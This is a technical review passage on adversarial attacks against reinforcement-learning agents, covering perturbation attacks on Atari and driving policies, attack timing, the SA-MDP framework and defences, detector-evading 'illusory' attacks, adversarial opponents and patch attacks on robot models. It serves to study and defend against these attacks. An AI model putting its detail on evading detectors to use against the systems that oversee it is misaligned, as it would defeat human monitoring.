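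In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) remove pedestrians from the camera image in a driving simulator, and the car drives on towards people who are still there. They object to Lp-bounded attacks because these rarely change what an image shows. With an L-infinity budget of 15/255, the noise was easy to see, but the pedestrians remained in the image. A small budget is meant to keep a classifier's correct label from changing. In the simulator, the correct action depends on who is actually on the road, so it stays the same however much the image changes, and a budget mainly serves to keep the attack from being noticed.

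### Continuous actions

A steering angle can take any value in a range. If the policy's angle varies smoothly with the observation, almost any perturbation changes it a little, so the smallest perturbation that changes the action has a size of practically zero. The definition therefore needs a threshold for how much change counts. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism* uses a threshold δ to define a δ-robustness radius for stochastic policies, which is the size of the smallest perturbation that moves the distribution of actions by more than δ. This definition requires the researcher to choose two distances, one between observations and one between distributions of actions.

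Total variation distance, a common way to compare distributions, works badly for deterministic policies with continuous actions. It is 0 if two policies choose exactly the same angle and 1 if they differ by even a millionth of a degree. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by adding random noise to the actions, which makes the two distributions overlap. For small changes, the distance is then proportional to the change in the action.

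They also designed an attack that needs no threshold. The maximal action difference attack (MAD) looks within a fixed budget for the observation that changes the distribution of actions most, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. *CIVA* (2026) gives the formula for a single action drawn from a bell curve with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ before the attack, and μ₂ and σ₂ under attack:

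KL = ½ × [ln(σ₂²/σ₁²) + (σ₁² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)/σ₂² − 1].

If the standard deviation stays at σ, the divergence simplifies to (μ₁ − μ₂)²/(2σ²). A shift of 0.1 in the average steering angle then gives a divergence of 0.5 if σ is 0.1, but only 0.02 if σ is 0.5. The same shift therefore produces a divergence 25 times as large for the less random policy. The divergence can also grow while the average action stays the same. For example, halving σ from 0.2 to 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.81, although the agent only acts more consistently.

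The KL divergence is at its minimum of zero when the observation is unaltered, so its gradient there is also zero. A gradient attack therefore has to start from a slightly perturbed observation. The algorithm in *CIVA* starts from no perturbation, so if implemented exactly as printed, it would never change the observation.

In *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared attacks on a policy's whole distribution over actions with attacks on single sampled actions. They argue that a single action is a poor target because the agent can often take a neighbouring action that works just as well. Their attack maximises the Bhattacharyya distance, which grows as the overlap between two distributions shrinks. The table shows the average reward in three simulated driving tasks, with an L-infinity budget of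 0.1 and 100 steps per attack.

| Task | No attack | PGD on sampled actions | Attack on the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 26.0 | 23.0 | 20.0 |
| Drive in a circle | 42.1 | 40.9 | 33.5 |
| Press buttons | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 |

The advantage over PGD is clear, though TPGD, another attack Duan and colleagues tested, came close in the first two tasks, with 20.7 and 33.8. In the button task, the attack did less damage when they replaced the Bhattacharyya distance with KL or either of two other distances. They report this comparison only for that task.

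*ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use a learned model of their environment, also rejects single actions as too narrow a target. One of its five attacks maximises the KL divergence between the policy's action distributions with and without the perturbation.

### The first attacks on trained policies

*Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) had already shown that adversarial inputs can fool DQNs, but its main attack interfered with training. Huang and colleagues describe their work as the first study of such attacks on policies that were already trained. Korkmaz also credits a concurrent paper by Kos and Song.

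Huang and colleagues chose four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. For each game, they trained five policies with DQN and five with each of two algorithms that produce stochastic policies, TRPO and A3C. They kept up to three of the best policies for each combination of game and algorithm, and averaged the return over ten episodes.

The attack used FGSM, the one-step gradient method, which requires a loss and a label. The label was the action to which the policy gave the highest probability, on the assumption that a well-trained policy usually picks good actions. The loss was the cross-entropy between the policy's action probabilities and a distribution that puts all the weight on this action.

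A DQN takes the action with the highest Q-value and does not assign probabilities to actions. A tiny change to the input almost never changes which action it takes, so the gradient of that choice is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore applied the softmax function to the Q-values when they computed the attack. Q-values of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9 become probabilities of 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29, which vary smoothly with the input. During play, the agent still took the action with the highest Q-value.

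This loss rewards any perturbation that makes the preferred action less likely, whichever action replaces it. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2017) argues that this may not make the worst action more likely, and proposes a loss that directly raises that action's probability. In the example, Huang's loss depends only on the preferred action's probability, so it is the same whether the probability taken from that action moves to the second-best action or to the worst.

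All the policies were vulnerable. In many cases, an L-infinity budget of 0.001 reduced the return by half or more. This budget is about a quarter of one brightness step in an 8-bit image, so the altered screens become identical to the originals when stored in that format. The result is therefore stronger evidence of how sensitive the networks are than of what an attacker could do through a screen or a camera. Zhang and colleagues later used ten-step PGD with a budget of one full brightness step, 1/255, to reduce a standard Pong agent's return from 21 to −21.

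DQN policies were more vulnerable than the others, especially to L-infinity attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. This is weak evidence about the training algorithms in general, because each combination of game and algorithm had at most three policies, and some had only one. Attacks also worked when Huang and colleagues computed the perturbations on a different policy for the same game, although they usually did less damage.

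### Why the L1 attacks were strongest

For the same ε, L1 attacks reduced the return most. Huang and colleagues conclude that an L1 attack may be the better choice when the changes need not be invisible. But the three budgets were not equally strict. For an input with d values, they were:

- ε for L-infinity;
- ε × √d for L2;
- ε × d for L1.

These budgets are the sizes, under each norm, of a perturbation that changes every value by ε. By the inequalities between norms, every perturbation within the L-infinity budget is also within the L2 budget, and every perturbation within the L2 budget is also within the L1 budget. A perfect L1 attacker can therefore raise the loss at least as much as an attacker limited by either of the other two budgets.

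With 28,224 values and an ε of 0.001, the L2 budget is 0.168 and the L1 budget is about 28. The L-infinity attacker can change every value by a thousandth of the brightness range. The L1 attacker can do the same, or change 28 values all the way from black to white. If the attacker spreads those 28 values evenly over the four screens, seven pixels change on each, enough to draw a small object such as Pong's ball.

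If the loss is linear, the L-infinity attack raises it by 0.001 times the sum of all 28,224 gradient magnitudes, which is about 28 times their average. The L1 attack raises it by the sum of the 28 largest magnitudes, provided those pixels have room to change fully. The L1 attack has the advantage because the largest magnitudes are usually much larger than the average, and never smaller.

Part of the ranking thus follows from the set-up. The experiment was still informative, because the L1 attack could have failed. FGSM relies on a linear approximation that is least reliable for large changes to individual pixels. But the size of the L1 attack's advantage depends on the rule for converting budgets. The usual L1 budget for CIFAR-10 is only about an eighth of what this rule would give. At the same ratio, the L1 attacker in the Atari experiments could have fully changed between three and four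 pixels instead of 28.

### Sensitive directions shared across states and games

An attacker who solves the minimisation problem for every observation must run a new search at each step. In the 2022 paper, Korkmaz tested whether one perturbation works throughout a game. The attack finds a small action-changing perturbation for one randomly chosen observation, scales it to a fixed L2 length and adds it to every observation in a different episode. The length is short enough that random noise of the same length does almost no harm.

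The table shows the impact on six games. An impact of 0 means no loss of score, and 1 means a score as low as if the agent had chosen the worst action every time. The perturbations come from a variant of Carlini and Wagner's attack that penalises both their L1 and L2 size.

| Game | Random noise | New perturbation for each observation | One perturbation from another episode | One perturbation from another game |
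|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| RoadRunner | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| JamesBond | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| TimePilot | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Pong | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

A perturbation computed for a single screen of one game could ruin play in another. Korkmaz takes this as evidence that policies trained on different games rely on similar fragile features of the images. But the effect depends on the attack. With Carlini and Wagner's original formulation, perturbations from another game had an impact below 0.05 in three of the six games.

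Adversarial training did not remove the shared weakness. Perturbations computed on an ordinary policy had an impact of 0.40 to 1.00 on adversarially trained policies for the same game, and of 0.24 to 0.66 when they came from another game. In *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz (2024) later combined the gradients from all the states an agent visits into a single most sensitive direction, and found that this direction differs between adversarially trained and ordinary policies. Both findings can hold because a policy can be vulnerable in directions other than its most sensitive one.

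In JamesBond, computing a new perturbation for each observation had an impact of only 0.10, while using a single fixed perturbation had an impact of 0.61. The individual perturbations pushed the agent towards many different actions, whereas the fixed one kept pushing it towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear the obstacles.

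## When an attack on a whole episode succeeds

An attack can change a policy's action without lowering the agent's reward. The agent in Pong chooses among six actions, but Kos and Song (2017) found in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* that these have only three different effects: the paddle moves up, moves down or stays still. An attack that replaces one action with another that has the same effect doesn't change the game.

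An attack can also do serious harm without changing the policy's preferred action. Suppose a stochastic driving policy brakes with probability 0.999 when a crash is otherwise certain, and a perturbation lowers this to 0.9. Braking is still the most likely action, but the risk of a crash at this step has risen from 0.1% to 10%. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) notes that if the attacker alters only observations, every loss must come from a poor action at some point. The size of the loss depends on which action the agent takes and when.

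### A two-step example

A robot has to pass a table and then stop at the top of a staircase. It reads one sensor value at each place, and it knows which place it is at. At the table, the reading is 0.51. The robot passes on the left if the reading is above 0.50 and on the right otherwise, and both ways are equally good. At the stairs, the reading is 0.55. The robot stops if the reading is above 0.50 and otherwise walks on and falls. The return is 1 if it stops and 0 if it falls.

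| Attack | Size of perturbation | Actions changed | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 of 2 | 1 |
| At the table | 0.01 | 1 of 2 | 1 |
| At the stairs | 0.05 | 1 of 2 | 0 |

The smallest perturbation that changes an action in the episode is 0.01, but it does no harm. One step later, a perturbation of 0.05 makes the whole episode fail. If the budget is 0.02, an evaluator who counts changed actions would report that the attack succeeds on half the steps, although the robot is never in danger.

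Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore measure success by the reward that the attacker takes away:

lost return = average return without an attack − average return under attack.

This makes success a matter of degree, and the attacker has more to decide than how large each perturbation may be. Lin and colleagues write the attack as

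minimise the expected return

subject to: observation shown at step t = sₜ + bₜδₜ, each bₜ is 0 or 1, and b₁ + … + b_L ≤ Γ.

Here δₜ is the perturbation at step t, bₜ indicates whether the attacker applies it, and Γ is the largest number of steps they may attack. An episode of L steps has 2ᴸ possible attack schedules, or about 10³⁰ for 100 steps, so nobody can try them all.

A single budget can also cover the whole sequence of perturbations, as in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026). With a total L2 budget of 1 over 100 steps, the attacker can perturb every step by 0.1 or a single step by 1. A per-step budget of 0.1 would allow only the first attack.

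### Choosing when to attack

Kos and Song used FGSM with an L-infinity budget of 0.001 to attack an agent trained with A3C to play Pong. Perturbing only every tenth frame did little damage. Computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the frames in between worked as well as computing a new one for every frame.

The most efficient attack used the policy's value function, which estimates the future reward from the current state. The attacker perturbed a frame only if its estimated value was above 1.4, assuming that the agent was then close to winning a point. This attack perturbed about 120 frames per episode and was much more effective than the attack on every tenth frame, which perturbed 125.

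A high value is an imperfect guide to timing. Just after the agent has hit a ball that its opponent can't reach, the value is high, but nothing the agent does next can lose the point. Lin and colleagues instead look at how strongly the policy prefers one action to another:

c(s) = highest action probability − lowest action probability.

The attacker computes c, the difference between the agent's highest and lowest action probabilities, and perturbs the observation only when c reaches a chosen threshold. If the probabilities are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, c is 0.88 and the choice of action probably matters. If they are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, c is only 0.03. The attacker uses Carlini and Wagner's attack to make the agent take its least preferred action, with an L-infinity limit of 0.007 on the perturbation. To get probabilities from a DQN agent, the attacker applies softmax to the Q-values, as Huang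 and colleagues did.

Across five Atari games, attacking 25% of the steps reduced the return as much on average as attacking all of them. In one Pong example, a perturbation at step 84, when the ball was close, made the agent miss, while one at step 25 had no effect on the score. The 25% figure is not a minimum, because c measures the policy's confidence rather than the reward at stake. Duplicate actions can also distort c. If a Pong policy divides its probability equally between two identical "up" actions, c is at most 0.5, even when the agent is certain to move up.

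Lin and colleagues also tried to lure agents into a chosen state. Their attack repeats four steps:

1. Sample 2,000 sequences of future actions and use a video prediction model to estimate where each one leads.
2. Keep the 400 sequences that end closest to the target, sample new sequences similar to them, and repeat until a plan emerges.
3. Perturb the current observation so that the agent takes the first action in the plan.
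4. Observe the result and plan again.

An attack succeeded if the final screen was close enough to the target screen in L2 distance. With fewer than 40 steps to reach the target, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where randomly appearing enemies are hard to predict. Because the targets came from random actions, reaching one did not necessarily lower the agent's score.

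### The state-adversarial decision process

Timing rules such as these are shortcuts. The state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, describes the best possible attack on a fixed policy. At each step, the attacker sees the true state s and chooses the agent's observation from an allowed set B(s), which can differ from state to state. In the experiments, B(s) is an L-infinity ball around s. The attacker can't change the rewards or the rules by which one state follows another.

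The policy is fixed, so from the attacker's point of view it is part of the environment. The attacker therefore faces an ordinary decision problem in which the "action" is the choice of observation and the reward is minus the agent's reward. The agent's expected return from state s under the strongest attack is

V(s) = minimum over o in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|o) × [R(s, a) + γ × average V of the next state],

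where π(a|o) is the probability of action a after observation o, and R(s, a) is the average reward for taking action a in state s. The term with γ allows for planning. An attacker may accept a harmless step now if it leads the agent somewhere worse. Zhang and colleagues prove that repeated use of this equation converges to the right values, although in large environments an attacker can only approximate them.

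A small example from the paper has three states in a circle, and in each the agent can stay or move to the next. It earns 1 for leaving state 1, 1 for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no attacker, the best policy moves on from state 1 and then stays put, for a return of 100. The attacker can show the agent any state. If the attacker shows state 2 when the agent is in state 1, and state 1 when it is in state 2 or 3, an agent following this policy always chooses the action that earns nothing, so its return is zero.

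A policy that ignores its observations and chooses at random earns 50 from every state, with or without the attacker. A policy that always stays earns 100 from states 2 and 3 but nothing from state 1. With the attacker present, no memoryless policy is best from every starting state, though an ordinary Markov decision process always has one.

An agent with memory that knows where it started could track its position from its own actions and earn 100 whatever the attacker shows it. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) studies agents and attackers with memory and gives the first algorithm for finding approximate equilibria between them.

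Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the loss:

largest loss ≤ 2 × [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × largest reward × largest change in the action distribution.

The last term is the largest change in the action probabilities, measured by total variation distance, that any allowed perturbation can cause. If γ is 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, this change is multiplied by about 19,800, but the return can't exceed 100. The limit is therefore informative only if the change is less than about 0.005, so it works better as a reason for a defence than as a guarantee.

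During training, the defence penalises the largest change in the action distribution within B(s). For a DQN agent, the penalty discourages any other action from being valued above the preferred one. The table shows average returns. The attack on the Atari games was ten-step PGD with a budget of 1/255. The attack on Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid, simulated robots that learn to move forward, was the strongest of five.

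| Task | Standard agent: no attack / attack | Defended agent: no attack / attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 / −21 | 21 / 21 |
| Freeway | 34 / 0 | 30 / 30 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 / 56 | 1,235 / 1,232 |
| Hopper | 3,168 / 733 | 3,523 / 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 / 914 | 4,912 / 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 / 884 | 6,624 / 6,074 |

The defence protects the Atari agents almost completely, but the best attack still cuts Hopper's return by more than half. Simply training on attacked observations worked badly. When half the training steps included an attack, Hopper's return fell to 174 even with no attack at test time.

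As with classifiers, a weak attack can make a policy look safe. An attack guided by the value network from training reduced the standard Walker2d agent's return only from 4,620 to 4,589. Zhang and colleagues' robust Sarsa attack trains a new Q-network for the fixed policy, with a penalty that keeps its estimates stable under small changes in the action. The attack then uses that network to find harmful observations, and it reduced the same agent's return to 914.

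For the defended Pong agent, Zhang and colleagues proved that no perturbation within the budget changes any action in the tested episodes, which also guarantees the return. In the game RoadRunner, the proof covered only 47.5% of actions, but the attacks did not lower the average score. The remaining actions may have been safe even though this was not proved, or changing them may not have affected the score. Zhang and colleagues consider a guaranteed return impossible for most tasks because the dynamics are too complex. *Certifying Lower Bounds* aims to provide such guarantees for policies that act on observations with added Gaussian noise.

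*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) applies the framework to conversations with language models. It says the theory requires optimal policies to be random or to use memory, and concludes that static guardrails cannot guarantee robustness. But the theorems show only that some decision processes have no optimal memoryless policy, and the certified Pong agent is deterministic and fixed.

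### Small changes to every screen

Lost return measures the harm, but an attacker who wants to avoid notice still has to keep the altered screens similar to the real ones. In the 2023 paper, Korkmaz combines the two requirements. A rule for altering observations counts as harmful if

LPIPS(s, ŝ) ≤ ε for every state s, and

return under attack < δ × return without an attack,

where ŝ is the altered observation and LPIPS is the learned image distance described earlier. A stricter version requires one rule to work against every policy in a given set, without using any information about the policies.

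The second condition fails for negative returns. If δ is 0.5 and a weak Pong agent has a return of −10, the condition requires a return below −5, which the agent already has without an attack. The experiments avoid this problem by reporting impact on the 0-to-1 scale from the previous section. The reported LPIPS values are averages, but the definition sets a limit for every state.

Korkmaz compared Carlini and Wagner's attack with simple image changes that need no access to the policy: shifts, rotations, blur, compression artefacts, and changes in brightness, contrast and perspective. The results below are for the perspective change, which moved each corner of the screen by at most three pixels.

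| Game | Carlini–Wagner: impact | Carlini–Wagner: LPIPS | Perspective: impact | Perspective: LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.982 | 0.066 | 0.998 | 0.040 |
| JamesBond | 0.451 | 0.262 | 0.865 | 0.012 |
| Pong | 0.995 | 0.613 | 0.996 | 0.014 |
| Riverraid | 0.928 | 0.271 | 0.968 | 0.042 |
| TimePilot | 0.567 | 0.134 | 0.624 | 0.044 |

In Pong, the perspective change did as much damage as Carlini and Wagner's attack at less than a fortieth of the LPIPS distance. But in BankHeist and TimePilot, blur had a larger LPIPS distance than Carlini and Wagner's attack.

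The comparison does not fairly test which kind of attack can be less visible. Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises a pixel norm, not LPIPS, so its perturbations need not be small under LPIPS. An attack that minimised LPIPS might do the same damage at a much lower LPIPS distance. Ghazanfari and colleagues also found, by attacking LPIPS directly, that it can exaggerate how visible adversarial noise is.

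LPIPS was also trained on photographs, so a value of 0.014 may not mean the same thing for a Pong screen, which is a few flat shapes on a plain background. Korkmaz relies on LPIPS and printed examples rather than human ratings of the screens.

The drop in score does not depend on LPIPS. In JamesBond, moving the screen by one pixel reduced the score to 70, compared with 285 under Carlini and Wagner's attack. A policy that fails after such a small shift is fragile, whichever distance we use to measure the shift.

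Korkmaz also tested agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' defence and with RADIAL, another form of adversarial training. At the strengths used in the main comparison, most changes had an impact close to 1 on both ordinary and defended agents, so these results give little evidence of which agents are more robust. The largest difference was in BankHeist, where blur had an impact of 0.003 on the agent with Zhang and colleagues' defence and 0.983 on the ordinary one.

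Tests that varied the strength of the change count against the defences, because the adversarially trained agents lost more than the ordinary ones across a wide range of settings. In one test, raising the brightness by between 3.1 and 20 steps, apparently on the 0 to 255 scale, ruined the adversarially trained agent's play and hardly affected the ordinary agent. This does not contradict the certificates for Pong, which cover changes of at most one step, but robustness to such small changes can come with greater fragility to larger ones.

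### Observations that stay plausible over time

Each altered screen can look normal while the sequence does not, for example if the ball jumps back and forth between frames. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, therefore compare whole trajectories, meaning the full sequence of what the agent observes and does. Their attacker minimises the agent's return subject to

KL(trajectories without an attack ‖ trajectories under attack) ≤ ε.

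The Kullback–Leibler divergence here compares two probability distributions over trajectories. If it is zero, no test on the agent's observations and actions can tell whether an attack is under way better than chance. Franzmeyer and colleagues call this a perfect illusory attack.

Their one-step example has two starting states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The agent earns an average of 1 if it sees the true state. An attacker who always shows the wrong state reduces this to 0 but swaps how often the two states appear, which an observer can detect over many episodes. A perfect illusory attacker always lies in the rarer state and lies half the time in the more common one, so the agent sees each state exactly as often as it would without an attack. The agent now earns an average of 1/6, so the attacker does less damage in exchange for staying hidden.

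In a perfect attack on a longer task, the attacker invents a false starting position and simulates what would follow from it. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the attacker might show the pole leaning left when it leans right. Each later observation shows how the imaginary pole would respond to the agent's actions, so the agent balances that pole while the real one falls.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested three attacks against a detector tuned to raise false alarms in 3% of normal episodes. The table gives the average return, with the detection rate in brackets. The SA-MDP and ε-illusory attacks had a budget of 0.2 per step, and the perfect attack had a budget of 1.

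| Task | No attack | SA-MDP attack | ε-illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9.3 (100%) | 11.0 (3.7%) | 30.1 (3.1%) |
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The ordinary attack does the most damage in every task, but the detector nearly always catches it. The team adjusted ε to the detector's sensitivity in each task, so the low detection rates for the ε-illusory attack partly reflect that choice, and a better detector might catch this attack. Perfect illusory attacks don't have this weakness, but in Hopper the perfect attack reduced the return by less than a third.

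Ten people also watched short videos of CartPole and Pendulum. They marked 34% of the normal videos as suspicious, 81% of those with the SA-MDP attack and 32% of those with the ε-illusory attack. With so few participants, this is only weak evidence that people can't tell videos with the ε-illusory attack from normal ones.

An attack can be small when measured screen by screen but large when measured over whole trajectories, or the reverse. If an attacker moves every Pong screen by two pixels, each screen is close to the original, but none matches a screen from normal play, so the KL divergence between attacked and normal trajectories is infinite. A perfect illusory attack has a KL divergence of zero, even when its observations are far from the true ones.

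Sun and colleagues say that illusory attacks do not scale to images. Their own method uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, and they separate two kinds of similarity over time:

- An observation is history-aligned if it could follow from what the agent has recently seen.
- A sequence of observations is trajectory-faithful if its total distance from the true states stays below a threshold.

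The version of the attack that removes pedestrians, described in the previous section, keeps the rest of the scene. Another version makes the driver believe that the car has already passed the pedestrian crossing. Its false observations are consistent with each other but not with the car's real history, so any independent information about the car's position would expose the attack. Both versions reduced returns by more than 50% in several environments.

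History alignment is a much weaker condition than a KL limit. It requires only that the next observation have a probability above zero, so a long run of very unlikely events would satisfy it. Sun and colleagues can't check the condition directly for images, so they use approximate measures.

### Opponents who alter no observation

An attacker may have no access to the agent's sensors but control another player in the same game, a case Gleave, Dennis and colleagues studied in *Adversarial Policies* (2019). The victims were simulated robots trained for at least 680 million steps against versions of their opponents. The adversary trained for 20 million steps against a fixed victim, seeing only the victim's actions.

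In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, while an adversarial one won 86%. The adversarial blocker stayed on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To test whether the adversary was simply a good blocker, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. This blind runner won 99% of its games against the adversary but only 22% against a normal blocker, so the adversary's wins depended on the runner seeing it. A blocker that did nothing won less than 1% of the time, so an unusual opponent was not enough by itself to make the runner lose.

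No version of the minimal-perturbation problem describes this attack, because the runner's observations are all true and there is no original observation to measure a distance from. The attacker is limited by the rules of the game and the physics of the robot's body. These limits affected the attack in a sumo game, where falling means losing, so the adversary had to kneel instead. It won 88% of games against one victim, but against two others it won only 62% and 45%, less often than normal opponents did.

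Training the runner further against the adversary reduced the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. The team then trained a new adversary against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the original had. The new adversary tripped the runner, so the runner's extra training had at least forced its opponent to interfere physically.

### Robots that follow instructions

Recent work has moved from games to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, put a patterned 3 cm-radius sphere in the robot's workspace. They optimised the pattern without access to the models' gradients, mainly to make tasks fail but also to push the arm off its path and make it shake. In simulation, the sphere reduced the average success rate of two models, Pi0 and RDT, by 31.2%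 to 39.9% over 13 tasks. The effect largely carried over to a real two-armed robot.

The sphere is visible, and the attack sets no limit on how far the camera image may differ from one without it. Yang and colleagues instead measure how far the arm's movement changes, by averaging the distance between its normal and attacked positions at each moment and dividing by the straight-line distance from the start of the normal path to its end. This measure detects disturbances that don't make the task fail, but it also gives a high score to an arm that takes a different route to the same object. If the normal path ends close to where it began, even a tiny deviation gets a very high score.

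Task failure is a more direct measure, as long as we know how often the robot fails without an attack. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) attacks the images, the instructions and the link between them, and reports failure rates above 60% for every type of attack. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), a printed 18 × 18 cm patch facing the camera raised a real robot's failure rate from 28% to 88% on one task and from 42% to 92% on another.
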